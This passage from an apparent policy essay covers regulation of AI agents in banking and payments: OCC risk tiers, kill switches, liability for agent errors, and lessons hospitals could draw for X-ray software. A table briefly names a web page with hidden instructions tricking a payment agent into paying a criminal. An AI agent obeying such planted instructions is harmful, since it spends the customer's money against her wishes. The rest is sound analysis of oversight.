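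In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. American federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The framework has four illustrative levels of risk. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest level and AI that assists with underwriting is one level lower. Examiners may also consider whether a bank can trace an output well enough to give a refused applicant the legally required reasons.

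Risk depends on what a system can do, not on how advanced it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple program that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Knight's software was of the first kind. The OCC also suggests limits on how fast an agent can act, circuit breakers and "kill switches", and it recognises that a reviewer who has to approve too many actions may provide little real oversight. None of this is binding, but supervisors were already asking similar questions. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that American regulators wanted to know what limits banks put on AI agents, how banks approve the agents' actions, and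 how they would shut the agents down. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

In the UK, the FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those rules make named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business, and the FCA can fine managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover generative AI and AI agents as well as older models. Under these, a firm would judge the importance of each use partly by how much it relies on the AI.

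### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Payment law, most of which predates AI agents, usually protects customers well against payments they did not authorise. In Britain a bank must normally refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, although the customer may have to bear up to £35, or the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. In the United States a customer loses at most $50 if she promptly reports a lost or stolen debit card, but she can lose more if she waits.

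When a customer gives a program access to her money, it is harder to say what she has authorised. For example, she might tell an AI agent to buy one train ticket for up to £100.

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her card details from the agent's provider | The bank, at first, which may then recover the money from others |
| A web page with hidden instructions tricks the agent into paying a criminal | Unclear |
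| The agent buys ten tickets | Unclear |
| The agent buys a ticket for the wrong day | The customer, unless the seller or the agent's provider gives a refund |

In the two unclear cases, the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access to her account, and she can reply that she never agreed to the payment. American rules on electronic transfers generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave her card or password to someone who misused it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unsettled whether this rule applies when the customer gave access to a program. Her position is better if the bank supplied the agent, because American law requires banks to investigate and correct their own mistaken transfers. Greenberg Traurig adds that the OCC holds a bank accountable for managing the risks of AI even when an outside vendor built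 or runs it.

A preset limit would help with the ten tickets. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the customer digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. A bank that receives the record could reject a £1,000 payment if the limit was £100, and the customer could use the record to show that she hadn't agreed to pay that much. The record wouldn't stop the agent from buying tickets for the wrong day if she never specified the date.

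As with trading, a limit on each agent doesn't control what many agents do together. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, American lawmakers worry that agents will take unauthorised actions in people's bank accounts. Senator Ruben Gallego also warned that agents looking for risk could cause bank runs. If a million customers' agents each moved $5,000 out of one bank on the same rumour, the bank would lose $5 billion of deposits, even though each customer had authorised her own transfer.

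### What hospitals could borrow

Medicine differs from finance in ways that affect how well these safeguards would work there.

| | Trading and payments | Lending | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the error? | Often, at a cost | Sometimes, if the applicant learns of it | Often not |
| Can money make up for it? | Usually | Partly | Only partly, after a serious injury |
| How quickly must someone decide? | Often in under a second | Seconds to weeks | Minutes in an emergency, days for many scans |
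| Who answers for it? | Mainly the firm | Mainly the lender | Often the clinician as well as the hospital |

People could not have reviewed each trade at 1,500 trades a second, so the finance industry had to find other safeguards. A hospital usually has time for a radiologist to read a chest X-ray, so it gives up more than finance did by removing human review. Caps and fixed limits also do little about a missed tumour.

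A hospital could still borrow the automatic stop to limit how many patients one fault affects. Suppose its X-ray software normally clears 60% of films, and a faulty update raises this to 75%. Of the next 200 films, it would clear about 150 instead of 120, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. A simple program could detect this and send every film back to the radiologists, perhaps on the same day. This check would not catch the few tumours that the software misses when it is working normally, because they hardly change the number of films cleared.

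The check that Knight skipped would be even easier to copy. Before a hospital uses a new version of its software, a second technician could confirm that every machine has it and test each machine on films with known findings. This takes far less work than reviewing every patient's film, and it is aimed at the faults that could harm the most people.

Making the firm liable for errors also partly suits medicine. When a bank refunds a stolen payment, no clerk has to defend her licence. A hospital and its software supplier could similarly accept claims over images that no radiologist has read, so that nobody becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. But Knight had every reason to avoid its loss and still had no working way to stop its system, so hospitals would need specific safety duties as well as liability. A hospital's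 chief executive could be required to certify the safety controls each year, though Knight's faulty certificate shows how easily that can become a formality.

Banks also have a better way to correct errors than waiting for complaints. Legal 500 reports that, after an AI "misfire", the OCC suggests that banks may identify every affected customer, assess each one's loss and independently verify that they have put things right. A hospital that discovers a fault in its X-ray software could similarly have radiologists reread the stored films, then call patients back. Patients would not have to suspect an error first, but the recall would help only those whose disease was still treatable.
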